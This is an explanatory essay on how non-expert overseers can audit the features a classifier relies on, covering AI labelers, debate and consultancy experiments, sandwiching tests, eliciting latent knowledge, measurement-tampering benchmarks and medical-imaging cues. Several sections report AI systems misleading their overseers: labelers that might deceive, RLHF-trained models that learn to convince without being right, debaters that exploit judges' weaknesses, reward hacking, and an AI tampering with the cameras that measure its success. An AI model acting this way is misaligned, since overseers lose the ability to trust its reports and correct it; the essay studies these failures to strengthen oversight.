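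General-purpose chatbots did far worse than dermatologists at diagnosing nail disorders in *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?*, which gave 17 dermatologists and four chatbots the same 20 cases. Nail specialists were right first time in 85.0% of cases, other board-certified dermatologists in 70.8% and residents in 58.3%. ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Claude averaged 25.0%. Chatbots have improved quickly, so current ones may do much better, and with only 20 cases the figure for any single chatbot is very uncertain. The gap between nail specialists and other dermatologists is likely to stay relevant for longer. An overseer who hears that an AI performs "like a dermatologist" should ask what kind of dermatologist, because a feature may depend on knowledge that most dermatologists lack.

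Current language models can supply some of the missing expertise. When Fel and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 what counts as real evidence of a collapsed lung, it correctly marked the chest drain as spurious. None of these studies shows that a language model can do this reliably when the overseer doesn't know enough to write such a prompt.

### When to use a language model

The strongest argument for AI labelers is that without them, features often go unlabeled. The researchers who tested DECODE for Kim and colleagues each used it to label about 93 features in two hours. At that rate, one person would need about 350 hours to label all 16,384. Jin and colleagues' automated procedure took about ten minutes for 128 features, so 16,384 would take roughly a day. A language model also covers many subjects, which helps when one SAE has features for drugs, contracts and computer code.

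A language model can also apply the same instructions to every feature. If an overseer learns halfway through an audit that doctors insert chest drains after the diagnosis, they can add this fact to the prompt and have the model repeat every judgement, which would be a heavy burden for a radiologist. But even with the same instructions, labels can change when new examples are drawn, and a consistent mistake affects every feature of the same kind.

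The labeling model may share some of the audited model's mistakes. If both learned from medical reports in which drains and collapsed lungs appear together, the labeler may accept a drain as a sign of a collapsed lung for the same reason that the audited model relies on it. Using a different company's model only partly helps, since Hossain and colleagues found that leading models' errors were strongly correlated when the models chose between answers. A labeling model might also deliberately mislead its overseer.

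An overseer who can't check a language model's verdict on a feature can sometimes check the fact behind it. "This feature is spurious" is hard for a non-expert to verify, but an overseer can look up whether "doctors insert the drain after they diagnose the collapsed lung", or ask a doctor in one sentence. The prompt should therefore ask for the fact behind the verdict and allow "cannot tell" as an answer. An overseer can also run the prompt with and without a suspected fact. If the verdict changes, the fact is worth asking a specialist to check. If it doesn't, the labeler may already know the fact or may be ignoring it, and the overseer can find out which only by testing the labeler on features with known answers.

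## Helping non-expert judges with debate, critique and decomposition

An overseer who can't judge a feature may still be able to judge an argument about it. In debate, two AIs defend opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge decides which is right. In critique, one AI looks for mistakes in another's answer. In decomposition, the overseer splits a hard question into parts that are easier to judge. All three methods address scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors do.

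The latest experiments suggest that debate helps human judges a little and helps AI judges inconsistently. They tested judges on questions about subjects such as science and detective stories, not on whether a feature is the intended one, so applying their results to an audit requires some guesswork. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

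### Debates about unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on subjects few people know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange involving Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a debate, two copies of the model defended opposite statements. In a consultancy, the format debate is usually compared with, a single copy defended one statement, which was false half the time, and the participant could question the model.

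The table shows accuracy in percent. The last row counts groups rather than individuals, and confident members' votes weigh more.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| Debate, then a weighted group vote | 45.8 | 65.3 |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was significant (p = 0.028), but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 judges ended up right, which is not clearly better than chance (95% interval about 47% to 67%). Some of the gain could also come from doubt rather than learning, since accuracy would have risen to 50% even if the debates had only persuaded people to drop their first answer and guess.

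The group votes are more encouraging, but letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. An overseer with several lay labelers would do better to collect their verdicts separately and count them.

Participants were also right more often when they were confident. In a larger pool of participants who had read a debate, 61.3% chose correctly, compared with 75.0% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgements were that confident, so an overseer who applied this cut-off to features would have to send almost three quarters of them to a specialist.

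AI judges gained less than people did. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time before reading the debates and 78.9% afterwards, but the drop was not statistically significant. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already answered most questions correctly before the debates, so they had less room to improve.

Debate may also help people who start with firm beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and people who were sceptical of it. Both groups judged claims about the disease more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy, though the improvement was larger among those who accepted the consensus.

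### Rhetoric and speaking order

Debate relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks can cancel that advantage. In the study, 369 people judged debates about detective stories they had not read. One AI accused the culprit, the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts of the story. In most debates, one side also used a trick: an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion, faulty logic, professional-sounding jargon or sheer length.

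The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, although none was significant on its own. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so an average trick would probably have less effect. But an AI trained to win debates might find more effective ones. Jargon is especially worrying in a medical audit because a lay judge can't easily tell necessary technical terms from unnecessary ones.

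Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues treat this gap as an effect of speaking order, but it may only mean that two of the four mysteries were easier. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two, so the design can't distinguish between these explanations. Running each debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

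People who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Differences between the stories may also account for some of this gap, but the gap is still a reason to direct judges to the evidence before they weigh the arguments. In a feature audit, that evidence would be the activating examples and the ablation results.

### Lacking a text and lacking a skill

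The best-known results in favour of debate come from experiments in which judges could not read the text under discussion. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), debaters argued about a story that the judge could see only in the quotations they provided. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When humans replaced AI in these roles, debate worked better and consultancy worse, so a more skilful consultant is not necessarily a safer one. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors in the human consultancies occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

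*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used AI debaters in a similar set-up. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

These judges needed no special skill. Anyone can understand a quotation from a story, and if one debater leaves out an important passage, the other can supply it. Medical knowledge is harder to supply. A debater can tell a lay judge that an irregular mesh of brown lines is a sign of melanoma, but the judge can't confirm this from the photograph.

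Debate has a weaker record when the judge has the same information as the debaters. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly unless the debaters had information the judge lacked. They also cite a 2026 finding by Elasky and colleagues that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

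Consultancy is also easy to beat because the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time, which an ordinary AI adviser would not have to do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) does not force its consultant to argue for a false answer, and it adds a critic to its debates who checks the answer. It found that debate still helped the weaker judges. The paper also describes work by Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared ways of overseeing an AI in four games. At a given gap in ability, debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the gap widened.

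GPQA, a question set that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, shows how wide the gap between specialists and non-specialists can be. Specialists wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry and deliberately made them hard to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specialists in the right field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised later. Highly skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, although they spent over half an hour on average and could use the web freely. Random guessing would give 25%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the others about 12%.

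Looking up when doctors insert a chest drain is far easier than answering a GPQA question. Deciding whether a faint shadow on an X-ray falls within normal variation is more like answering one, because a non-expert can find facts about shadows through a web search but won't gain the skill to read them.

### A debate over one feature

In a hypothetical audit of a classifier that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, one influential feature is active on dark streaks in the soft tissue outside the ribs. Two AIs debate whether the classifier should use this feature, each citing a medical claim that is true in general. One argues that it should, because the streaks are air that has leaked from the damaged lung. The other argues that it should not, because air can also get under the skin when a doctor inserts a chest drain, so the feature may be picking out patients who are already being treated.

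| Claim in the debate | Can a non-expert check it? |
|---|---|
| The feature is active on dark streaks outside the ribs | Yes, by comparing strongly and weakly activating images |
| Ablating the feature lowers the score for a collapsed lung | Yes, by running the ablation |
| Nine in ten of the activating images also show a drain | Yes, after learning what a drain looks like |
| The classifier is for patients whom no one has treated yet | Yes, the overseer should know this |
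| Inserting a drain can force air under the skin | Yes, by looking it up |
| The streaks are air and not a fold of skin | No, this takes a radiologist |
| In these patients, the air was there before the drain | No, this takes earlier X-rays and someone who can read them |

The ablation result supports neither side, because both AIs accept that the classifier uses the feature. The count of drains is more useful. It makes the second AI's explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, since most patients with a collapsed lung have a drain anyway.

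The overseer can use the debate to find the claim on which the verdict depends, which here is whether the air was there before the drain. A radiologist with access to the earlier X-rays can answer that without knowing what an SAE is. A lay judge who tried to settle the whole debate would have to choose between two plausible causal explanations, and might choose the better-written one.

Breaking the verdict into claims in this way is a form of decomposition. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that some parts of a hard question will remain hard, and that experts may disagree about them. Decomposition is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

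*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* models the value of such checks using how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time and three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time. Repeating the check works for claims about where a feature is active, because the labeler can keep drawing new images. Repetition doesn't help with claims about when the air appeared, because a lay labeler has no way to check them.

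### A sandwiching test for feature labels

Sandwiching is an experimental design for testing whether an aid like debate works. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues developed it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Researchers choose a task on which an AI model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who mark the results at the end.

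Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which people could chat with a language model while answering multiple-choice questions. One set of questions came from school, university and professional exams. The other was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which people could not read in full within the five-minute limit. Existing answer keys replaced the experts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

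| | Exams | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Estimate for experts, or for people with time to read | 90.0 | 93.5 |

A useful summary is the share of the expertise gap that the aid closes:

(accuracy with the aid − accuracy alone) / (expert accuracy − accuracy alone)

This comes to 55% for the exams and 63% for the stories. Each figure comes from four participants, after the researchers excluded one person per task who did far better without help than the others. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which a real overseer never would. The model also made them overconfident. When their pooled answer to an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

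Their habits are worth copying, even though the model was far weaker than today's. They asked it for specific facts and definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer would not influence them. They also asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation between questions, which exposed inconsistencies. A labeler could likewise ask an AI what a tube on an X-ray is for, and when doctors insert it, before asking whether a classifier should use it.

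A sandwiching test of feature labeling could use the collapsed-lung classifier. Researchers would randomly assign people without medical training to judge features alone, with an AI adviser, or after a debate. The test would need features that radiologists judge well and lay people judge badly, which rules out features for spelling mistakes or gendered pronouns. All participants would know the classifier's purpose and see the same activating examples and ablation results.

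Planted cues could provide part of the answer key. For the other features, three radiologists who know how the hospital collected the images could each judge relevance without seeing the others' answers. The researchers should report features on which the radiologists disagree separately, because a lay judge's answer can't be marked right or wrong when there is no agreed answer to compare it with.

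The main measures would be sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how much each feature affects the output, and the share of the expertise gap that each aid closes. The researchers should also record confidence and the AI's accuracy on its own. If the AI alone does as well as the people it advises, those people may only be copying it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 75%, the experiment would need about 150 independent verdicts per group. In practice it would need more, because verdicts from the same person or about the same feature are not independent.

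### Questions on which specialists disagree

When an answer key comes from specialists' judgments, its reliability is limited by how much they agree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) faced this problem in *TASTE*, which tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers in the field scored AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

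Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time. The other models were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the remaining 18. On pairs like those 18, models tended to favour the proposal that better answered the question, although they were instructed not to focus on that. Part of the failure therefore came from applying the wrong standard rather than from lack of knowledge.

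Baig and colleagues credit the combination of discussion and keeping only strongly confident judgements with raising agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%. The confidence filter seems to matter more. Across all confidence levels, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after it. Among strongly confident judgements, it rose from 59% to 68%, but each of these two figures is based on fewer than 80 comparisons. For a feature audit, this suggests asking specialists how confident they are and not treating their unsure judgements as ground truth.

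AI does better when an experiment can settle the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored models on how efficiently they designed a series of experiments to solve a research problem. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An overseer might therefore trust an AI to design ablations that show what a feature does, but be warier of its opinion on whether the feature belongs in the model.

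### Answers trained to convince

Debate and critique help less if training has taught the AI to sound right to the people who judge it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues studied models trained to earn human approval. Although no one had instructed the models to mislead, the training made them better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People with only a few minutes to check each answer accepted wrong ones more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about a story and 18 for programming problems.

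Later researchers have tried using debate in training, with mixed results. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Also in 2026, Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted.

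AI labelers could learn to mislead in the same way. If a developer rewarded a labeler whenever lay overseers accepted its verdicts, the training would favour reasons that lay people find convincing. GPT-4V's written explanations made lay people more likely to accept wrong diagnoses of moles, even though the model had no special training to persuade them. A safer approach is to reward the labeler only for verdicts on features whose status is already known, and to watch for the overseers' approval rising without a matching rise in accuracy.

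## When nobody can recognise the intended feature

A sandwiching test needs experts who can mark the answers. If a model has learned something about its subject that no person knows, no such experts exist, and the overseer has to choose between features without their help. Marks (2024) formulated this situation as a precise problem in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* and argued that methods like SHIFT, in which a person reads a classifier's features and removes the irrelevant ones, would fail on the problem's hardest cases.

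### Two classifiers with the same answers

Two classifiers C₁ and C₂ are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs if C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every input x in the set. Marks's problem has three parts:

- A task described in words, such as deciding whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung. The description implies a full range of inputs D, each with a correct label.
- Two classifiers. One does the intended task and the other does a different one, so the first is more accurate on D.
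- An ambiguous part of D, written Dₐ, on which the two classifiers are behaviourally identical.

The overseer has to work out which classifier is more accurate on all of D. They may examine the internal activity of both, but they have no labeled examples on which the two disagree. In the hard version, they have no task data from outside Dₐ, although they may use general data such as a language model's training text. In the relaxed version, they may also see unlabeled inputs from the rest of D.

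Suppose every patient with a collapsed lung in the overseer's data has a chest drain, and no one else does. A classifier that detects collapsed lungs and one that detects drains then give the same answers on this data. With unlabeled X-rays from elsewhere, the overseer could find images on which the two disagree, and would probably notice that one classifier's answers always match whether a drain is present. In the hard version of the problem, the overseer can only inspect the classifiers' internals.

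SHIFT solved an easy case of the hard version of the problem, though with one classifier instead of two. To compare two classifiers, Marks would list the influential features of each, identify those that look like red flags for the task, and prefer the classifier with fewer red flags. Weighting each red flag by its effect on the output would make the comparison safer.

One commenter on the post doubted that SHIFT had solved the hard version. The researchers had interpreted the features using general text from The Pile, which mentions female professors and male nurses, the kind of example that the hard version rules out. Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies alone would probably have been enough, because a feature that is active only on female pronouns is easy to recognise. He conceded that those biographies could not rule out a feature for "female pronouns that refer to a nurse", but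 he considered that hypothesis a bit crazy. He also accepted that larger models and subtler behaviour might cause more serious problems.

His answer works for pronouns because everyone has a sense of which hypotheses are crazy, but a lay labeler has no such sense about X-rays. A feature for "air under the skin, but only in patients with a drain" may sound contrived to the labeler, but a radiologist would take it seriously.

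### "True" and "true according to smart humans"

Marks expects the reading step to fail completely in a case with two classifiers that label factual statements true or false. One gives the best guess of a model that knows more than any person, and the other gives a smart human's best guess. They agree on statements that people can check, such as "Paris is the capital of France".

The first classifier presumably relies on a feature for "true" and the second on a feature for "true according to smart humans". Both features are active on the statement about Paris and inactive on the claim that the capital is Lyon. A labeler who compares their activating examples on checkable statements sees the same pattern for both, so the overseer doesn't know which feature is the intended one and still doesn't know which classifier to trust.

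Domain expertise cannot settle which feature is the intended one when a statement goes beyond human knowledge, because the wrong feature tracks the opinion of the best available experts. The chest drain case is different because a radiologist knows more about drains than a lay labeler does, and so can explain the drain.

The overseer may still be able to identify the feature that tracks human belief, because opinions are observable. If the two features disagree about a statement that no one can check, the overseer can ask experts for their best guess. A feature that keeps matching those guesses is probably the one for human belief. The other feature may still not track truth, since it might track something else that correlates with truth on easy statements, such as how plausible a sentence sounds. The method also fails if the unwanted feature tracks what people would conclude after far more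 study than the overseer can pay for.

The argument builds on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI chooses plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans produce good footage only because someone has tampered with the camera, and the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere to predict the footage correctly.

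An obvious remedy is to train a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The training uses simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into an answer.
- The human simulator works out what a person who saw the footage and the planned actions would believe.

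The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers wherever people are right. If people mislabel 1% of the training cases, the direct translator's answers differ from the labels in those cases while the human simulator's always match, so training favours the human simulator.

The predictor may also divide up the world differently from people. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a person thinks of the diamond as inside the vault or in a robber's pack, while the predictor records what is at each point in space. A labeler might then read every feature correctly and find none that shows whether the diamond is safe, because working that out requires many features together.

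*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) has since stated the problem formally, using diagrams of how a model's training environment relates to the model's own picture of the world. It describes the same failure, in which a model naturally learns to give the answers that people would judge to be true.

Some evidence suggests that models represent truth and belief separately. Researchers look for such representations with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that truth probes generalise reasonably well from limited labels. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), researchers trained one probe to separate true statements from false ones and another to separate what people in a past era believed from what they did not. The two probes' directions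 were nearly perpendicular, so the model represented the two properties separately.

That is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which of the old beliefs were false. No one can list the mistakes that today's experts share. The researchers also warn that a truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is, and a labeler would have trouble distinguishing that from truth on familiar examples.

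Marks suggests studying a feature's role in the network as well as its activating examples. For instance, a feature for human belief might depend on features about people and what they can observe, while a feature for truth might not. Another commenter proposed a related warning sign, which is that a classifier's answer depends on a feature for how smart the questioner is. Both are research ideas and not yet working methods.

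### Looking for the cameras

Marks also proposes starting with problems in which the bad classifier must represent something plainly suspicious. His example is measurement tampering, where an AI interferes with the measurements that people use to judge its success. In the vault, the good classifier detects whether the diamond is there, and the bad one detects whether the camera shows it, so the bad classifier's output must depend on the camera. An overseer who knows nothing about vault security can still recognise a feature for the camera, because they chose the camera as the measurement. Marks thinks solving measurement tampering would be almost as useful as solving ELK in general.

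The proposal is attractive because it requires the overseer to understand how they measure success rather than the subject itself. However, a good classifier may also need features for the camera, because it would use footage as evidence about the diamond unless there were signs of tampering. Finding a feature for "someone has covered the camera" therefore doesn't show which classifier the overseer has. The overseer also needs to know how the feature affects the answer. A faked picture of the diamond should make the bad classifier more likely to answer "safe", but not the good one.

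The approach also assumes that tampering looks different inside the model from the normal way of getting good measurements. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines whether that difference would be enough to detect tampering. The Center has been looking for training methods that rely only on tampering being "weird" in this sense.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four sets of test cases. One consists of short programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a list that starts with a diamond. Three measurements check the greatest shine of any item in the list, the greatest hardness of any item, and whether the list's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In a fake positive, all three checks pass although the diamond is gone. In one program, the robber leaves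 behind a rock as hard as a diamond while the protector overwrites the other two checks.

The training data contains 5,000 simple programs on which the measurements are always right. It also contains 20,000 other programs with measurements but no true labels. Of these, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives. This matches Marks's relaxed version. The aim is to rank real positives above fake ones.

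Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. Roger and colleagues contradict themselves on whether these methods did nearly as well as a classifier trained on the true labels. On a second dataset, of stories about an AI that has to earn a profit, the best method did much worse than such a classifier. On a third, about whether a program is correct, no method made much progress.

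None of these methods involves a person reading features, so the results don't settle whether Marks's proposal works. He wanted interpretability researchers to try the benchmark, and said he would worry about the field if its tools could not solve it.

The stories also show that a suspicious-looking feature can mislead. Roger and colleagues deliberately included AIs that pursue a real profit through hacking, identity theft or forgery. A labeler who rejected every feature that represents forgery could remove evidence that the money was really there.

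### Medical cues that specialists could not name

Medical AI models already use cues that specialists did not know about. They can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina and race from a chest X-ray, although doctors do not train to do either. In the Google study *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues trained classifiers for these and six other tasks, with an AUC of 0.94 for sex and 0.96 for race.

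To find out what the classifiers used, the researchers trained a generator that redraws an image with one visual attribute increased or decreased. They kept the attributes that most often moved a classifier's prediction by more than 0.15. Changing one attribute at a time keeps a striking difference from hiding a subtle one.

A panel then examined the results. It included machine learning engineers, social scientists and a clinical specialist for each type of image (an ophthalmologist for eyes and a cardiothoracic radiologist for chest X-rays). The specialist proposed what had changed, and the whole panel discussed why the classifier might find it useful, paying particular attention to confounding, where another factor links the cue to the label. The table lists some of the attributes.

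| Prediction | Change that made it more likely | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes running inwards from the edge of the lens | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Confounding: both go with the patient's sex and age |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | A change in exposure | Confounding: hospitals often use portable machines for sicker patients, and exposure varies more on these |
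| Black patient | Smaller upper lungs | Confounding: rates of lung disease, or of screening for it, may differ |
| Black patient | Lower collarbones | Confounding: may depend on the patient's position and the type of X-ray |
| Black patient | Bones that stand out more | Unresolved: may reflect bone density, for reasons the data cannot show |
| High blood sugar | Paler eyelid edges | Plausible: may reflect a gland disease that is more common in people with diabetes |
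| Male patient | More visible blood vessels behind the retina | Unresolved: earlier research suggested the opposite |

The eyeliner example shows why the panel needed more than a doctor. Anyone can see eyeliner, and an ophthalmologist knows that it does not cause low haemoglobin, but explaining why it predicts low haemoglobin takes knowledge of who wears eyeliner and who tends to be anaemic.

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that these interpretations are hypotheses, and some are easy to doubt. The panel expected higher collarbones to make the classifier more likely to predict that a patient was Black, because collarbones look higher on bedside X-rays and Black patients are in hospital more often. When the result went the other way, the panel pointed out that White patients were overrepresented among the bedside X-rays in this dataset. That may be correct, but the panel had an explanation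 for both the result and its opposite, so neither explanation is confirmed. The direction of the exposure effect is also uncertain, because the paper links abnormality to overexposure in one place and to underexposure in others.

The cue for high blood sugar also comes from a fairly weak classifier, with an AUC of 0.70. The researchers meant to study only classifiers with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, but this one and three others fell short.

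For some attributes, the experts could see the image change but could not describe the change clearly or explain it. Lang and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so the study cannot show what share of a model's cues specialists are unable to understand.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Experts may be able to learn a concept they did not recognise at first. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

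They looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that might explain its plans. Let zₜ⁺ be the activations t moves into the line of play that AlphaZero prefers, and zₜ⁻ the activations at the same point in a worse line that it considered. The researchers looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t up to T

Such a vector measures something more present throughout the better plan. The inequality is reversed for concepts that a good plan avoids.

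Many such vectors are useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. First, they kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Then they kept only the concepts that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

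| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The published standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because each gain is a whole number, and no set of whole numbers with this average and this pattern of rises and falls has a standard error below about 0.3. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still reasonable evidence of improvement.

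It is weaker evidence that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may have just learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level already search for unusual ideas.

The grandmasters were not given a name or description for any concept. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it straight away. The pawn's new position makes a later queen sacrifice work. The researchers could describe the concept behind these moves only roughly, but the grandmaster who studied it went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. People can apparently learn to use a concept they cannot put into words.

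Not every concept could be learned from a few examples. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, describes one that favours space and active pieces over winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the training but rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle afterwards.

For an audit, this kind of teaching could help a specialist predict when an unfamiliar feature will be active, but it would not show whether the model should use the feature. If AlphaZero had a bad habit, the grandmasters could have learned it just as well, and their scores would still have risen. In chess, people can test a habit by playing the moves and seeing who wins. A doctor who learned to recognise an unnamed pattern in retinal photographs would still need evidence from patients to judge whether the model should use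 it.

### Spurious, legitimate and not yet known

These cases call for three verdicts. A feature is spurious if someone can explain why it predicts the label even though it isn't what the task is about, as with the eyeliner. It is legitimate if someone can connect it to the task, as with the spokes of a cataract. If it predicts the label and no one can explain why, the verdict should be "not yet known".

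The paler eyelid edges belong in the last group, because the panel's explanation is plausible but untested. So does hobnailing, the pattern in lung tumours that pathologists recognised but had not previously linked to a gene mutation. The "debatable" cues in skin-cancer classifiers differ slightly, because dermatologists could suggest explanations for them but had not settled whether a classifier should use them.

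An audit that allows only the labels "spurious" and "legitimate" forces the labeler to guess when they can't recognise a feature. Rejecting every feature that no one can explain discards any real discoveries among them, while accepting them all keeps any that are confounded. Either way, the overseer can't distinguish the guess from a verdict based on knowledge.

A simple calculation shows what the overseer loses. Let p be the probability that a feature is legitimate, R the cost of removing a legitimate feature and K the cost of keeping a spurious one. The expected cost is pR if the overseer removes the feature and (1 − p)K if they keep it. An investigation that costs c and settles the matter is worthwhile if

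c < min(pR, (1 − p)K)

Suppose that K is 10, R is 5 and c is 1. If p is 0.95, keeping the feature has an expected loss of 0.5, so investigating it isn't worthwhile. If p is 0.7, keeping the feature is still better than removing it (an expected loss of 3 against 3.5), but investigating it is better than either. A labeler with only two options would mark both features "legitimate", and the overseer could not tell which one to investigate.

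"Not yet known" also differs from a lay labeler's "don't know", which a specialist may be able to resolve in a minute. A cue that specialists can't explain may require new research. The overseer should therefore record who could not explain the feature and what evidence would settle the question. For the eyelid edges, the overseer could test the panel's explanation by checking whether patients with paler edges have the gland disease. For a feature that might track either truth or human belief, the overseer may not be able to name any such evidence, and has to decide whether to use the model without an answer.

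## Tests that do not depend on recognising the feature

Even when no one recognises a feature, an overseer can change the input, the data or the model and measure what happens. These tests require much less subject knowledge than judging whether the feature is relevant, but they all require some, because someone still has to set up the test sensibly or explain its result.

### Hiding the diseased area

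Masking hides the part of an image where the disease should be visible. If a model still predicts the disease, it must be using something else. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tried this on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained networks on full X-rays, X-rays with the lungs hidden and X-rays showing only the lungs. The mask followed either the exact outline of the lungs or a rectangle around them.

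With a rectangle covering the lungs, the networks still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 and 0.60. The image outside the rectangle therefore contained more information about the diagnosis than these three facts.

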